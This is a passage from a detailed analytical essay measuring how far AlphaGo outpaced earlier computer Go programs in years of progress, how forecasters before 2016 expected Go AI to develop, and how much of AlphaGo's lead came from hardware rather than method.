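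| Previous best | AlphaGo version | Lead in stones | Interval in years | Years of progress, one stone a year | Years of progress, one stone in 26 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zen, March 2012, by handicap | March 2016 | 3.5 or more | 4 | 3.5 or more | 7.6 or more |
| Zen, March 2016, by handicap | March 2016 | 2.5 or more | 0 | 2.5 or more | 5.4 or more |
| Zen, 2015, through Dickhut and Fan Hui | Distributed, October 2015 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 8.7 |
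| Crazy Stone, 2015 | Single machine | 4.2 | Under 1 | 4.2 | 9.1 |
| Crazy Stone, 2015 | Distributed, October 2015 | 5.3 | Under 1 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Zen19X at 7 dan | Distributed, October 2015 | 4.3 | 0 | 4.3 | 9.2 |
| darkfmcts3 at 5 dan | Distributed, October 2015 | 6.3 | 0 | 6.3 | 13.6 |
| Crazy Stone, 2015 | March 2016 | 7.9 | About 1 | 7.9 | 17.1 |

None of these figures adjusts for hardware, and AlphaGo used far more of it than its rivals.

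The long-run rate seems better for judging whether AlphaGo was unusual in the history of computer Go. It covers several generations of methods, including slow and fast periods, while the recent pace depends on one program's step between neighbouring ranks. At long-run rates of 0.66 to 1 stone a year, a lead of 4 to 5.3 stones represents four to eight years of progress. The recent pace is suited to the narrower question of how long the older methods would have needed to catch up if they had kept improving as slowly as they did after 2012. That would have taken around ten years, assuming nobody else added neural networks, but several teams already had.

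Much of the lead also made up for the slowdown. Crazy Stone reached 5 dan on KGS in January 2012. If programs had kept gaining one rank a year, the best would have been 8¾ dan by October 2015. The best established rank was still 6 dan, 2¾ ranks below that trend. A lead of 5.3 stones over a 6 dan program would put AlphaGo at about 11¼ dan if the scale went that high, or 2½ years ahead of the trend. The four-stone estimate would put it 1¼ years ahead.

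### How long the lead lasted

AlphaGo's lead in years can also be measured by when other programs reached a similar level. According to computer-go.info, Zen beat Cho Hye-Yeon, a 9-dan professional, with two stones in July 2016, though it lost twice to Chou Chun-Hsun at the same handicap that summer. Later that year it won one of three games against Cho Chikun, another 9-dan professional, without a handicap. In March 2017, DeepZenGo, the corporate-backed version of Zen, and the Chinese program Fine Art each beat the 7-dan professional Ichiriki Ryo in an even game.

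Other programs began beating strong professionals in even games about a year to a year and a half after AlphaGo's match with Fan Hui. These programs were probably close to AlphaGo's strength in October 2015, but these few results don't show that they had matched it.

The year and a half is much shorter than the four to eight years from the long-run rates, but DeepMind had published its method in January 2016, so other teams could copy the value network instead of having to invent it. They also had more money, since the Japanese internet company Dwango was supporting DeepZenGo. That time therefore shows how quickly well-funded rivals could follow a published design, and is only weak evidence of when one of them would have reached this level without AlphaGo.

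### Monte Carlo tree search by the same measure

Monte Carlo tree search brought a larger total gain than AlphaGo did, but over several years. The first two rows of the table use KGS ranks and start from GNU Go in mid-2006. All three rows assume the long-run rate of one stone a year.

| Advance | Gain in stones | Time taken | Years of progress | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNU Go to MoGo, May 2008 | 4.5 | 2 years | 4.5 | 2.5 |
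| GNU Go to Crazy Stone, January 2012 | 9 | 5.5 years | 9 | 3.5 |
| Crazy Stone to distributed AlphaGo | 5.3 | Under 1 year | 5.3 | 4.3 to 5.3 |

In DeepMind's ratings, the gap between GNU Go and Crazy Stone, 1,498 points, is also larger than the gap between Crazy Stone and distributed AlphaGo. But Go programs took about nine years to gain those 1,498 points, an average of 166 a year.

Progress was also slow before 2006, so the Monte Carlo gain looks larger too when it is converted to years at the rate just before it. Goliath was at about 11½ kyu in 1991, which makes GNU Go's 5 kyu a gain of 6½ ranks in 15 years, or 0.43 a year. At that rate, the nine ranks gained by January 2012 represent about 21 years of progress, and the first 4½ represent about ten. The ten-year figure is close to the 11.4 years for AlphaGo at Crazy Stone's pace. The estimate is rough because the 1991 rank comes from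 handicap games and the later one from KGS. GNU Go was also not necessarily the strongest program of 2006, and a stronger starting point would shrink the Monte Carlo gain.

The main difference is that AlphaGo was far ahead of other teams' programs the first time it played in public, while no earlier Monte Carlo program moved far ahead of the one before it on the full board. Monte Carlo tree search made programs improve faster for about five years. It gave no lead on the full board at first, as Crazy Stone's fifth place in 2006 shows. After that, the handicap record against top professionals never improved by more than two stones at once. The two-stone improvement came six months after the previous record, about a year and a half ahead of trend. AlphaGo moved the same record from four stones to an even game in one step.

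### Published estimates

The nearest thing to a published estimate comes from Brundage, who wrote before the Lee match that AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui was "perhaps" a few years ahead of schedule. He judged this from the ranks programs had reached and did not calculate it. His estimate agrees with the 1¼ to 2½ years by which AlphaGo was ahead of the line from 2012. He added that the trend came from small teams with modest hardware and data, so people should have expected a large, well-equipped project to beat it. He did not think it was obvious whether AlphaGo was ahead of a trend adjusted for team size, hardware and data.

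Others described the jump without giving its size in years. Silver and colleagues called single-machine AlphaGo "many dan ranks stronger" than any previous program; the gap was about four ranks. Jon Diamond, who headed the British Go Association, also thought that programs had become much stronger all at once. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a wiki page about the views of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, quotes a stronger claim, that AlphaGo contained little technical innovation and yet "broke trends on Go performance".

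The blogger srconstantin disagreed, writing that deep learning had not proved better than the trend line in Go. The post relies partly on DeepMind's tournament ratings, and it dates Crazy Stone to 2008, Fuego to 2010 and Pachi to 2011. However, DeepMind tested the 2015 version of Crazy Stone, which was rated at 1,929 points. If that had been its rating in 2008, AlphaGo's lead would have taken seven years to build, at 0.75 dan a year, and there would be no jump to explain. The post's other evidence is a graph of AlphaGo's strength on different amounts of hardware, which has no dates and so can't show whether AlphaGo was ahead of the trend.

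Jumps in some other technologies were much larger by this measure. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* looked mostly at cases that seemed likely to contain jumps. It found eleven jumps of ten to a hundred years in the size of the Royal Navy's largest class of warship from 1637 to 1876 using one measure of tonnage, and six using another. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of earlier ships. If a notable jump is one of at least ten years, AlphaGo falls short at the long-run rate of progress and just qualifies at Crazy Stone's rate.

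The warships' jumps also depend on the trend AI Impacts assumes for ship growth. They appear with a straight line or an exponential curve, but with a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster than an exponential one, no jump of more than ten years remains.

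## What forecasters expected before AlphaGo

In October 2015, AlphaGo was one to two and a half years ahead of where programs would have been if they had kept gaining a rank a year after 2012. Many people were far more surprised than that lead suggests. Even a program that only keeps up with the trend will surprise anyone who expected progress to stall, though people who know that a large company has started working on the problem may not find it surprising when a program beats the trend.

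### Long forecasts from the 1990s

In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the astrophysicist Piet Hut predicted that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". His forecast appeared in The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), which argued that Deep Blue's brute-force search was ineffective at Go. That was a fair view of alpha-beta search, but Hut's forecast also depended on nobody finding a better method in that time.

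Results at the time suggested a much earlier date than Hut's forecast. Programs in the Ing challenges had gained about six ranks from 1991 to 1997. HandTalk, at 5½ kyu, was then 13½ ranks below 9 dan, roughly the level of the best professionals. At one rank a year, programs would have reached that level in 2011, whereas Hut's forecast implied one rank every seven years. In *Notch one more for computers*, Wei cited the forecast alongside Crazy Stone's 2013 win over Ishida Yoshio with a four-stone handicap. By then, programs had closed most of the gap.

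People who bet on the question were more optimistic. Three weeks after the Times article, Finney (1997) reported in *Re: Computers and games* that the odds on the Foresight Exchange, an online betting game, implied about a 60% chance that a computer would become Go champion before 2020. Finney took this to mean that the bettors did not expect it soon, since computers would be far more powerful by 2020.

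David Levy, a chess master who had correctly predicted that a program would beat the world chess champion in 1997, thought the same wouldn't happen in Go until about 2035. He wrote in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play* that Go has too many possible moves, and that strong players often can't explain why a move is good, so programmers can't turn their knowledge into rules. Players' difficulty explaining their moves accounts for much of the trouble with knowledge-based programs. But Monte Carlo programs depended much less on such explanations, and AlphaGo's policy network learned from experts' moves without needing any. Levy wrote in 2016 that his Go prediction had been wrong.

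### The bet between Tromp and Cook

In 1997 Darren Cook, a British programmer, surveyed Go programmers and others about when a program would first reach 1 dan. According to *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012), he also asked when one would beat world champions. John Tromp, a Dutch 1 kyu player, found the answers optimistic and wondered whether people would still give them with $1,000 at stake. He offered to bet that he would not lose a ten-game match to a program before 2011, and Cook accepted.

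computer-go.info puts the strongest programs of 1997 at around 1 kyu, which would have left them one rank short of 1 dan. The handicap games put HandTalk at 5 or 6 kyu. If Cook's respondents also started from 1 kyu, they probably underestimated how far programs still had to go.

The match was shortened to at most seven games and took place in London in December 2010. The original terms allowed any hardware Cook could bring to the playing site. He and Tromp later agreed that a $5,000 hardware limit was reasonable, and that Cook could connect to a remote computer after the first two games. In *The Shodan Go Bet* (2010), a thread on a Go forum, 22 of 36 voters expected Tromp to win and 7 chose the computer. Tromp beat The Many Faces of Go 4–0.

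The result is weak evidence on whether the optimists of 1997 were wrong. Zen, which was probably stronger than Many Faces, did not take part because its author declined. It had already reached 3 dan on KGS, where ranks are slightly easier to reach than in Europe. Tromp had also improved by two ranks since 1997 and was now a European 2 dan, so Cook needed a stronger program than the one he had asked about in his survey. In January 2012, about a year after winning the bet, Tromp lost a rerun 3–1 to Zen, which was running on a single 12-core computer.

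### Trend lines and expert judgement

In 2007, Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, predicted that a machine would beat the best Go players within ten years. He expected it to use alpha-beta search and thought Monte Carlo methods would not play a significant role. AlphaGo did beat the best players within that time, but it used Monte Carlo tree search.

In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extended the trend in past computer Go results and forecast that programs would pass the best humans in four years, according to Brundage.

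Two forecasts from 2014 were more cautious. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade if that rate continued. Coulom told Wired magazine that a machine would win without a handicap in "maybe ten years", adding that he didn't like making predictions. In 2015 Brundage asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of two-player poker, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling said five years at most.

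The table compares these forecasts with AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in March 2016.

| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Hut | 2097 or later | Judgement | At least 81 years late |
| 1997 | Foresight Exchange | 60% before 2020 | Bets | Happened in time |
| After 1994 | Levy | About 2035 | Judgement | 19 years late |
| 2007 | Hsu | By 2017 | Judgement | Happened in time |
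| 2011 | Yamashita | 2015 | Trend | 1 year early |
| 2014 | Bostrom | About 2024 | Trend | 8 years late |
| 2014 | Coulom | About 2024 | Judgement | 8 years late |
| 2015 | Bowling | By 2020 | Judgement | Happened in time |

The forecasters were not all predicting the same event. Coulom's answer was about a win without a handicap, which AlphaGo achieved against Fan Hui in October 2015. For forecasts about beating the world's best player, a stricter date is May 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0. Measured against that date, Yamashita's forecast was two years too early, and the forecasts with 2020 deadlines were still correct.

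Brundage argued that forecasts based on models generally do better than intuition, and that the few actual extrapolations of Go progress "weren't that far off". The table supports this claim only weakly, because it contains two extrapolations and Bostrom's did no better than Coulom's guess. Bowling relied on judgement and was right, though his upper limit of five years was easier to meet than a specific date.

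Bostrom's conclusion also doesn't follow easily from his rate. At one dan a year, a program would gain ten dan in a decade, but Crazy Stone had reached 6 dan on KGS by March 2014, about three ranks below the best professionals. Counting each professional dan as a full rank would put 9p nine steps above an amateur 6 dan, which is close to ten, but professional steps are much smaller than that. A forecaster might have had good reason to expect the last few ranks to take longer, but that forecast would no longer simply extend the trend.

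### Whether Yamashita was right for the right reason

Yamashita's forecast of 9 dan in 2015 looked reasonable in 2011. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* lists Zen at 1 dan on KGS in 2009 and 4 dan in 2011, a gain of 1½ ranks a year. Reaching 9 dan by 2015 required a slightly slower gain of 1¼ ranks a year. The post also suggested that the existing version of Zen might become world champion with a few more orders of magnitude of computing time.

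Progress then slowed for Zen and the other Monte Carlo programs. At their pace since early 2012, they would have needed six to twelve years from October 2015 to get from 6 dan to 9 dan. If Yamashita meant that programs like Zen would keep improving at their earlier pace, he was wrong, and his date proved right only because AlphaGo added two neural networks and used much more hardware.

However, a long trend can include changes of method. Computer Go had already advanced through influence functions, pattern libraries and playouts, and a forecaster could extend its record without knowing what would come next. This argument is stronger for a trend measured over decades than for one measured over Zen's first few years. The next table shows when programs would have reached 9 dan under each of the two assumptions. The recent rates are those estimated earlier from handicap games and KGS ranks.

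| Starting date | Best rank used | Recent ranks a year | 9 dan at the recent rate | 9 dan at one rank a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1997 | 5½ kyu | 1.0 | 2011 | 2011 |
| Mid-2006 | 5 kyu | 0.43 | 2036 | 2019 |
| January 2012 | 5 dan | 1.5 | 2014 | 2016 |
| March 2014 | 6 dan | 0.46 | 2020 | 2017 |

Extending the recent rate of progress gives dates from 2011 to 2036, and the estimate moved by more than twenty years when Monte Carlo programs began improving quickly. Extending the long-run rate gives dates from 2011 to 2019. The long-run rate would have been the better guide, but nobody in 1997 had the decades of reliable results needed to calculate it. Levy's prediction of 2035 is almost exactly what the slow progress up to 2006 implied, though he gave no such calculation.

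The ranks add some uncertainty. A reader of the 2012 post estimated that Zen would play at about European 3 dan in slow tournament games, two ranks below its KGS level, because people make more mistakes in fast games than programs do. The post's author replied that a slower version of Zen also held 5 dan on KGS, but later accepted the reader's estimate. Two extra ranks would move the third row's long-run date from 2016 to 2018.

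Coulom had estimated the gap to professionals at about five stones, so his forecast of ten years implied a gain of half a stone a year, close to Crazy Stone's actual pace from 2012 to 2014. He seems to have judged his own kind of program correctly but missed how much a different design could add. Yamashita, whose predicted date was nearly right, had a less accurate picture of Monte Carlo programs than Coulom did.

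### "At least a decade away"

Silver and colleagues wrote in their AlphaGo paper that people had thought a program was at least a decade away from beating a professional without a handicap. Coulom is the clearest example of an expert with a similar view, though he had said "maybe ten years", not "at least". Big Think, drawing on the Wired article, wrote that "experts predict" at least ten more years of human superiority, which made one programmer's hesitant answer look like a consensus.

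Others shared Coulom's view. Toby Manning, the treasurer of the British Go Association, refereed AlphaGo's match against Fan Hui and had expected Fan to win. In *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, which Scientific American reprinted from Nature, he described a general feeling among Go players that programs would take "another 10 years or so" to reach professional level. This was one person's impression of what players thought, and most players had no special knowledge of Go programs.

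Brundage objected that claims of general surprise arguably rested on cherry-picked opinions, and said he knew of no rigorous survey of experts. He and others had said publicly, well before DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win, that Coulom was too pessimistic. He also cited Alex Champandard's report that game AI experts at a meeting about a year earlier had generally agreed that Google or another large organisation could speed up progress with a concerted effort.

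Brundage's own examples aren't a survey either, and he published them after the Fan Hui match. One of them, Bowling's answer, came from a private conversation. The examples do show that informed people disagreed. The view Champandard reported is especially useful because it included the condition that mattered, whether a large company would join in. Small teams had made nearly all the earlier progress, so a forecast for Go programs in general depended heavily on that condition.

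Expectations were also changing quickly. Coulom and Bostrom made their forecasts before Clark and Storkey published their move-prediction network in December 2014. That month, MIT Technology Review ran a headline, listed on the Chessprogramming wiki, saying that neural networks looked "set to thrash" the best human players. The prediction was bold because the network played at only 4 to 5 kyu. A year later, the magazine's *How Facebook's AI Researchers Built a Game-Changing Go Engine* suggested that people might be about to lose their mastery of the game.

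On 22 December 2015, Adrian (2015) posted the question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* on Metaculus, a forecasting site. According to *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), users' forecast was 30% before news of the Fan Hui result and 90% afterwards. It did not go higher because users disagreed about whether the match was official enough to count.

The jump from 30% to 90% shows that the news surprised forecasters, but the question covered only one year. If the chance had been 30% every year, the probability of waiting more than ten years would have been about 3%. Another person recalls the earlier forecast as nearer 20%, which would raise that probability to 11%. Neither forecast fits easily with a belief that success was at least a decade away. But the 131 people who eventually answered were not necessarily experts, and some may have joined only after the announcement.

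### Forecasts for the Lee Sedol match

After AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, forecasters disagreed about whether it would beat Lee Sedol. Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the project that solved checkers, told Nature that he would bet on Lee Sedol, but that AlphaGo might reach the top within a year or two. He pointed out that Deep Blue's predecessors had begun regularly beating chess grandmasters in 1989, eight years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Hajin Lee, the secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50% chance. Brundage thought AlphaGo had a very good chance, partly because DeepMind was still improving it.

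Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) drew 571 forecasters. On the eve of the match, their combined forecast gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning, which had changed little since early February. The final forecast of 98% isn't evidence of foresight, because AlphaGo had won the first two games by the time the question closed.

People later disagreed about how surprised forecasters had been. Eliezer Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, had given AlphaGo about a 20% chance. When a reader pointed to the 65% figure, he replied that this was the whole crowd's forecast and that he had meant only the superforecasters. At least one superforecaster on Good Judgment Open did give AlphaGo only 8%, but one forecast isn't enough to establish what superforecasters believed as a group.

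## How much of AlphaGo's strength came from the hardware it played on

Some game AI experts had expected Go programs to improve faster if a large company made a concerted effort, and such a company could supply computers as well as people. Against Fan Hui, AlphaGo ran on 1,202 CPUs (general-purpose processors) and 176 GPUs. When Huang announced the AlphaGo paper on the computer Go mailing list, a member who signed as Hideki admired both the idea of training a value network and the "surprising power of the cloud". The effects of the method and the hardware are hard to separate, but DeepMind published enough test results to attempt it.

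The hardware AlphaGo played on supplied its playing compute, the computation a program uses to choose its moves during a game. Playing compute does not include the computation used to train the networks beforehand.

### Brundage's argument

On 8 March 2016, the day before AlphaGo's first game against Lee Sedol, Brundage argued that hardware played a critical role in AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

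1. AlphaGo used far more hardware than its rivals. Its largest version had 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, and Brundage found no current rival with more than about 36 CPUs.
2. AlphaGo's rating rose steeply with hardware, from about 2,200 to well over 3,000.
3. The version with one GPU was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than Zen19X.
4. It is therefore unclear how much AlphaGo gained over earlier programs on equal hardware. Brundage thought the answer was "probably some", but less than the published gap.

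He added that comparing distributed AlphaGo with Crazy Stone mixes two separate records: the best play a small team can get from modest computers, and the best that more than a dozen leading researchers can get from a huge cluster. Novack, in *Google's AlphaGo defeats Fan Hui 2p, 19x19, no handi, 5-0*, also noted that AlphaGo's machine was huge even compared with the larger ones at computer Go tournaments. For a program, he wrote, extra processing power has the same effect as a slower game clock.

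In DeepMind's tournament, single-machine AlphaGo used more hardware than its rivals. It ran on 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, while Crazy Stone used 32 CPUs, Pachi and Fuego 16 each, Zen 8 and GNU Go 1, all without GPUs. According to Silver and colleagues, each program had its own machine with identical specifications and ran in the best configuration it supported. Zen left most of its machine idle because it could not use more than 8 CPUs.

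Facebook's darkfmcts3 is evidence against explaining AlphaGo's strength by hardware alone. By Brundage's count, its largest version used 64 GPUs and 8 CPUs; Tian and Zhu reported 44 GPUs for the version that held 5 dan on KGS. Either way, it had several times as many GPUs as single-machine AlphaGo but ranked below Crazy Stone, which had none. Unless darkfmcts3's GPUs were much slower than DeepMind's, AlphaGo must have used its GPUs more effectively.

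### AlphaGo's rating on different hardware

The second premise comes from tests in which DeepMind ran AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, with two seconds per move. A search thread is one of the parallel processes that explore the search tree.

| Version | Search threads | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single machine | 1 | 48 | 8 | 2,203 |
| Single machine | 2 | 48 | 8 | 2,393 |
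| Single machine | 4 | 48 | 8 | 2,564 |
| Single machine | 8 | 48 | 8 | 2,665 |
| Single machine | 16 | 48 | 8 | 2,778 |
| Single machine | 32 | 48 | 8 | 2,867 |
| Single machine | 40 | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| Single machine | 40 | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| Single machine | 40 | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| Single machine | 40 | 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
| Distributed | 12 | 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| Distributed | 24 | 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
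| Distributed | 40 | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| Distributed | 64 | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

The gains shrink as the hardware grows. Doubling the search threads from one to two added 190 points, while doubling them from 16 to 32 added 89. The second GPU added 557 points, the next two added 112, and the last four added 40.

The cluster that played Fan Hui had 25 times as many CPUs and 22 times as many GPUs as the full single machine. It was 250 points stronger, a gain of about 56 points for each doubling of the GPUs. The early doublings helped much less, since a version with eight times as many GPUs as the single machine was only 47 points stronger. That version had just 12 search threads, and it probably also lost time sending positions between machines. The largest version, with 280 GPUs, won 53% of its games against the 176-GPU version, which could be due to chance.

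srconstantin concluded from these results that exponential growth in hardware produces only roughly linear growth in Elo, or less, and that doing better requires new algorithms. The numbers support this. From two GPUs to 280, AlphaGo gained 430 points in about seven doublings, or 60 per doubling. Pachi and MoGo gained similar amounts at high numbers of playouts. Apart from the step from one GPU to two, AlphaGo was no better than the older programs at turning extra hardware into strength.

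### Dividing the lead over Crazy Stone

Crazy Stone had a rating of 1,929 in DeepMind's tournament, 1,211 points below distributed AlphaGo. The hardware tests divide that gap into three steps:

| Step | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|
| From Crazy Stone on 32 CPUs to AlphaGo on 48 CPUs and one GPU | 252 |
| From one GPU to eight | 709 |
| From one machine to the cluster | 250 |

If the first step measures the better method and the other two measure hardware, then hardware accounts for 959 points, or nearly four fifths of the lead. Brundage did not do this calculation, but his third premise suggests it. Still, "only slightly higher" understates the one-GPU version's lead of 252 points, which corresponds to winning 81% of games and is worth about 1.1 dan, or roughly a year of progress at the long-run rate.

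The comparison also mixes thinking times, since Crazy Stone was rated at five seconds a move and the one-GPU version at two. The eight-GPU version has a rating of 2,890 in both sets of tests, and the distributed version has the same 77% score against it, with the same margin of error. DeepMind may have carried results over from one set to the other, or given the wrong time for some of the games. If it carried the 2,890 over, the one-GPU version's 252-point lead over Crazy Stone is right only if eight GPUs are as far ahead of one at five seconds as at two. Extra time usually helps the slower version more, so the real lead was probably somewhat larger.

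A more serious problem is that hardware's share of the lead depends heavily on taking one GPU as the starting point. With two GPUs, AlphaGo was already 809 points above Crazy Stone, and all further hardware added only 402. Starting from two GPUs instead of one therefore cuts the hardware share from nearly four fifths to one third.

The one-GPU version lost 95% of its games to the two-GPU version and 96% to the eight-GPU version, so its low rating did not come from a few unlucky games. Silver and colleagues don't explain the jump, but their timings suggest a cause. The match version's policy network took 4.8 milliseconds per evaluation, so a single GPU could complete about 400 evaluations in two seconds, shared between the policy and value networks. In the same time, the 40 search threads could run up to 80,000 playouts, at about 1,000 a second each, so most of the search must have gone ahead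 with little help from the networks.

That would make the one-GPU version a badly balanced program. DeepMind did not test one GPU with fewer than 40 threads or with a smaller network, and a version designed for one GPU might have played well above 2,181. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* describes a common pattern in AI research, in which a new capability first takes a lot of computation and refinements later reduce the amount needed. If AlphaGo followed that pattern, its first version's results on a small machine understate what the method could do there.

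### Why the order of the steps matters

Even with perfect measurements, the lead would not divide neatly into hardware and method. Single-machine AlphaGo led Crazy Stone by 961 points. One way to divide that lead is to change the method first, on a machine with one GPU, and then add the other seven GPUs. The method then accounts for 252 points and the hardware for 709, or 74% of the lead.

The other way is to change the hardware first by giving Crazy Stone AlphaGo's machine. It would then have 48 CPUs instead of 32, which is 0.58 of a doubling. Coulom estimated that doubling a program's speed was worth about 100 points, so the extra CPUs would add at most about 58. The eight GPUs would add nothing, because Crazy Stone cannot use them. Changing the method then adds the remaining 903 points, so hardware accounts for 6% of the total gain.

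Both calculations are correct. The method alone adds 252 points and the hardware alone adds 58, so 651 of the 961 points appear only when a program has both. Neural networks gave Go programs a use for GPUs, and without GPUs the networks are too slow to guide a large search. Averaging the two calculations gives hardware a 40% share, but this way of dividing the 651 points is only a convention and adds no information about either program.

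The narrower question of how much AlphaGo gained from a cluster that small teams could not afford is easier to answer. In a discussion of AI forecasting with Cotra and Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that the AlphaGo that played Fan Hui was four to five stones stronger than the programs of 2012, and he attributed one of those stones to greater playing compute. His one-stone estimate matches the gap of 250 points, or 1.1 dan, between the single machine and the cluster. It also treats the single machine's eight GPUs as ordinary equipment.

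Whether AlphaGo's single-machine version ran on ordinary hardware is open to dispute. A reader of Lemire's *Artificial intelligence is mostly a matter of engineering?* (2016) quoted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as saying that this version was also very strong. Lemire replied that "one machine" did not mean one processor, and that this machine probably cost at least as much as dozens of ordinary PCs. If a small team could be expected to own at most two GPUs, the estimate of AlphaGo's hardware advantage rises from 250 points to about 400, or 1.7 dan.

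### How much hardware Crazy Stone would need

If better hardware explains most of AlphaGo's lead, Crazy Stone should catch up when run on a faster computer. At 100 points per doubling of computation, it would need 9.6 doublings to close the 961-point gap with single-machine AlphaGo. That is about 780 times as much computation as it used in the tournament, equivalent to 25,000 CPUs instead of 32, or 65 minutes a move instead of five seconds. For single-machine AlphaGo's hardware to provide that much computation, each of its eight GPUs would have to be worth about 3,100 CPUs. Matching the distributed version would take 12.1 doublings, or about 4,400 times Crazy Stone's tournament computation.

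These figures are optimistic because the older programs gained less from each successive doubling. At 50 points per doubling, Pachi's gain at the top of its tested range, Crazy Stone would need about 19 doublings to match single-machine AlphaGo, and a five-second move would take 35 days.

If the gains kept shrinking, Crazy Stone might never catch up. Suppose the first doubling is worth 100 points and each later one is worth 10% less than the one before. The total gain, 100 + 90 + 81 + ..., would stay below 1,000 points. Crazy Stone would need about 31 doublings, or two billion times the computation, to match single-machine AlphaGo, and it could never match the distributed version. Pachi's gain shrank faster than this, halving over about four doublings.

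Nobody knows whether the gains would keep shrinking at that rate. AlphaGo's method needed the hardware, but even on the optimistic figures, hardware alone could not plausibly have replaced the method.

### Comparing CPUs with GPUs

Brundage's conclusion about "equivalent hardware" requires some way of comparing a CPU with a GPU. A GPU performs the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. This suits neural networks but not conventional playouts, in which each move depends on the one before and the program has to check patterns and captures along the way. The number of CPUs a GPU is equivalent to therefore depends on the program, and for Crazy Stone it is zero.

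Comparing programs by number of chips favours whichever program uses the more powerful kind. Comparing them by arithmetic operations per second would give AlphaGo a large hardware advantage, even though its rivals had no use for the extra operations. Price or electricity use would be a fairer measure for a team deciding what to buy, but DeepMind published neither.

The version of AlphaGo with a single search thread shows how much the choice matters. In two seconds, one thread could run about 2,000 playouts. Crazy Stone had 32 CPUs for five seconds, or about 80 times as much processor time for its search. Yet the one-thread version had a rating of 2,203, which is 274 points higher than Crazy Stone's. By CPU time AlphaGo was the far more efficient program, and by GPU time it was infinitely more wasteful. (Some of the other 47 CPUs may have helped to run the networks, so the factor of 80 is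 a rough maximum.)

AlphaGo without either network was rated 472 points below Crazy Stone, but this is not a fair measure of its strength without GPUs, because that version leaves out most of what was new in AlphaGo. A fairer test would run the networks on CPUs, where they would be slower, and let the developers choose smaller ones.

### What the cluster contributed to the matches

The cluster mattered more to the match results than its 250-point rating gain might suggest, because DeepMind rated single-machine AlphaGo almost exactly as strong as Fan Hui. The table shows each version's chances in a five-game match against him, based on the published ratings.

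| Version | Chance of winning a game | Chance of winning at least three of five | Chance of winning 5–0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU | 1.5% | Under 0.01% | Practically zero |
| Eight GPUs | 47% | 45% | 2% |
| Cluster, 176 GPUs | 79% | 94% | 31% |

Without the cluster, DeepMind might well have had to wait for a better version of AlphaGo before it could announce a win over a professional. These probabilities are rough because Fan Hui's place on that scale is uncertain.

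For the Lee Sedol match, Brundage extended the hardware trend to the equivalent of five minutes a move, which is 150 times the two seconds used in the tests, or just over seven doublings. The projected rating rose to about 3,500, his estimate of Lee's level. He concluded that more hardware and thinking time might be enough to match Lee, even without a better program.

The projection assumed more time per move than AlphaGo had in the match. With two hours for its share of a 250-move game, AlphaGo had about one minute a move, or two if it also searched during Lee's turns. At 50 points per doubling, the shorter time lowers the projection by about 65 points. The ratings used for the projection also come from games among versions of the same program, which may inflate the gains. AlphaGo's 4–1 win could not test the projection, because DeepMind had been improving the program for five months.

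Better hardware alone is unlikely to explain AlphaGo's estimated gain of 600 points between October and March. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* reports that AlphaGo used about the same computing power as against Fan Hui, but also cites The Economist's figure of 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. In DeepMind's tests, a cluster of that size was only 28 points stronger than the one used against Fan Hui. Google has also said that AlphaGo used its tensor processing units, chips it designed for neural networks, which might have been much faster. But at 56 points per doubling of computation, a 600-point gain would have required about 1,700 times as much.

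Brundage also thought, more convincingly, that nobody could have built a superhuman Go program 10 or 20 years earlier, even with the same algorithms. If computing power doubles every two years, a 2005 cluster with as many chips as AlphaGo's would have had about a thirtieth of its power, equal to about 38 of its CPUs and 5.5 of its GPUs. That is slightly less than single-machine AlphaGo used, and that version was about even with Fan Hui and well below Lee. A 1995 cluster would have equalled about one CPU and a sixth of a GPU, too little to match even the one-GPU version.

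### The missing experiment

Brundage suggested running Crazy Stone or Zen19X on a cluster comparable to AlphaGo's. He thought Facebook's darkfmcts3 on equivalent hardware might be the best comparison, but it had gone offline after AlphaGo's victory. Neither test seems to have taken place. The wiki page *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes a broader proposal from AI Impacts to have someone with only a 1970s or 1980s understanding of neural networks try to match current results on modern hardware.

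The older programs' tests allow a rough prediction for Crazy Stone. Going from 32 CPUs to 1,202 is 5.2 doublings, which at 100 points each would raise its rating to about 2,450. Pachi gained only about 33 points per doubling when it spread its search over many machines, and at that rate Crazy Stone would reach about 2,100. AlphaGo on the same cluster would still be 690 to 1,040 points ahead, or 3 to 4½ dan.

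This prediction concerns only conventional Monte Carlo programs, which would not use any of the 176 GPUs. Zen19X and darkfmcts3 are harder to predict because they already used neural networks. If either had come close to AlphaGo on the same cluster, Brundage would have been largely right about the value network and the rest of DeepMind's design, even though a cluster could not have brought Crazy Stone that close.

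## Estimates of the share of compute over the whole history of computer Go

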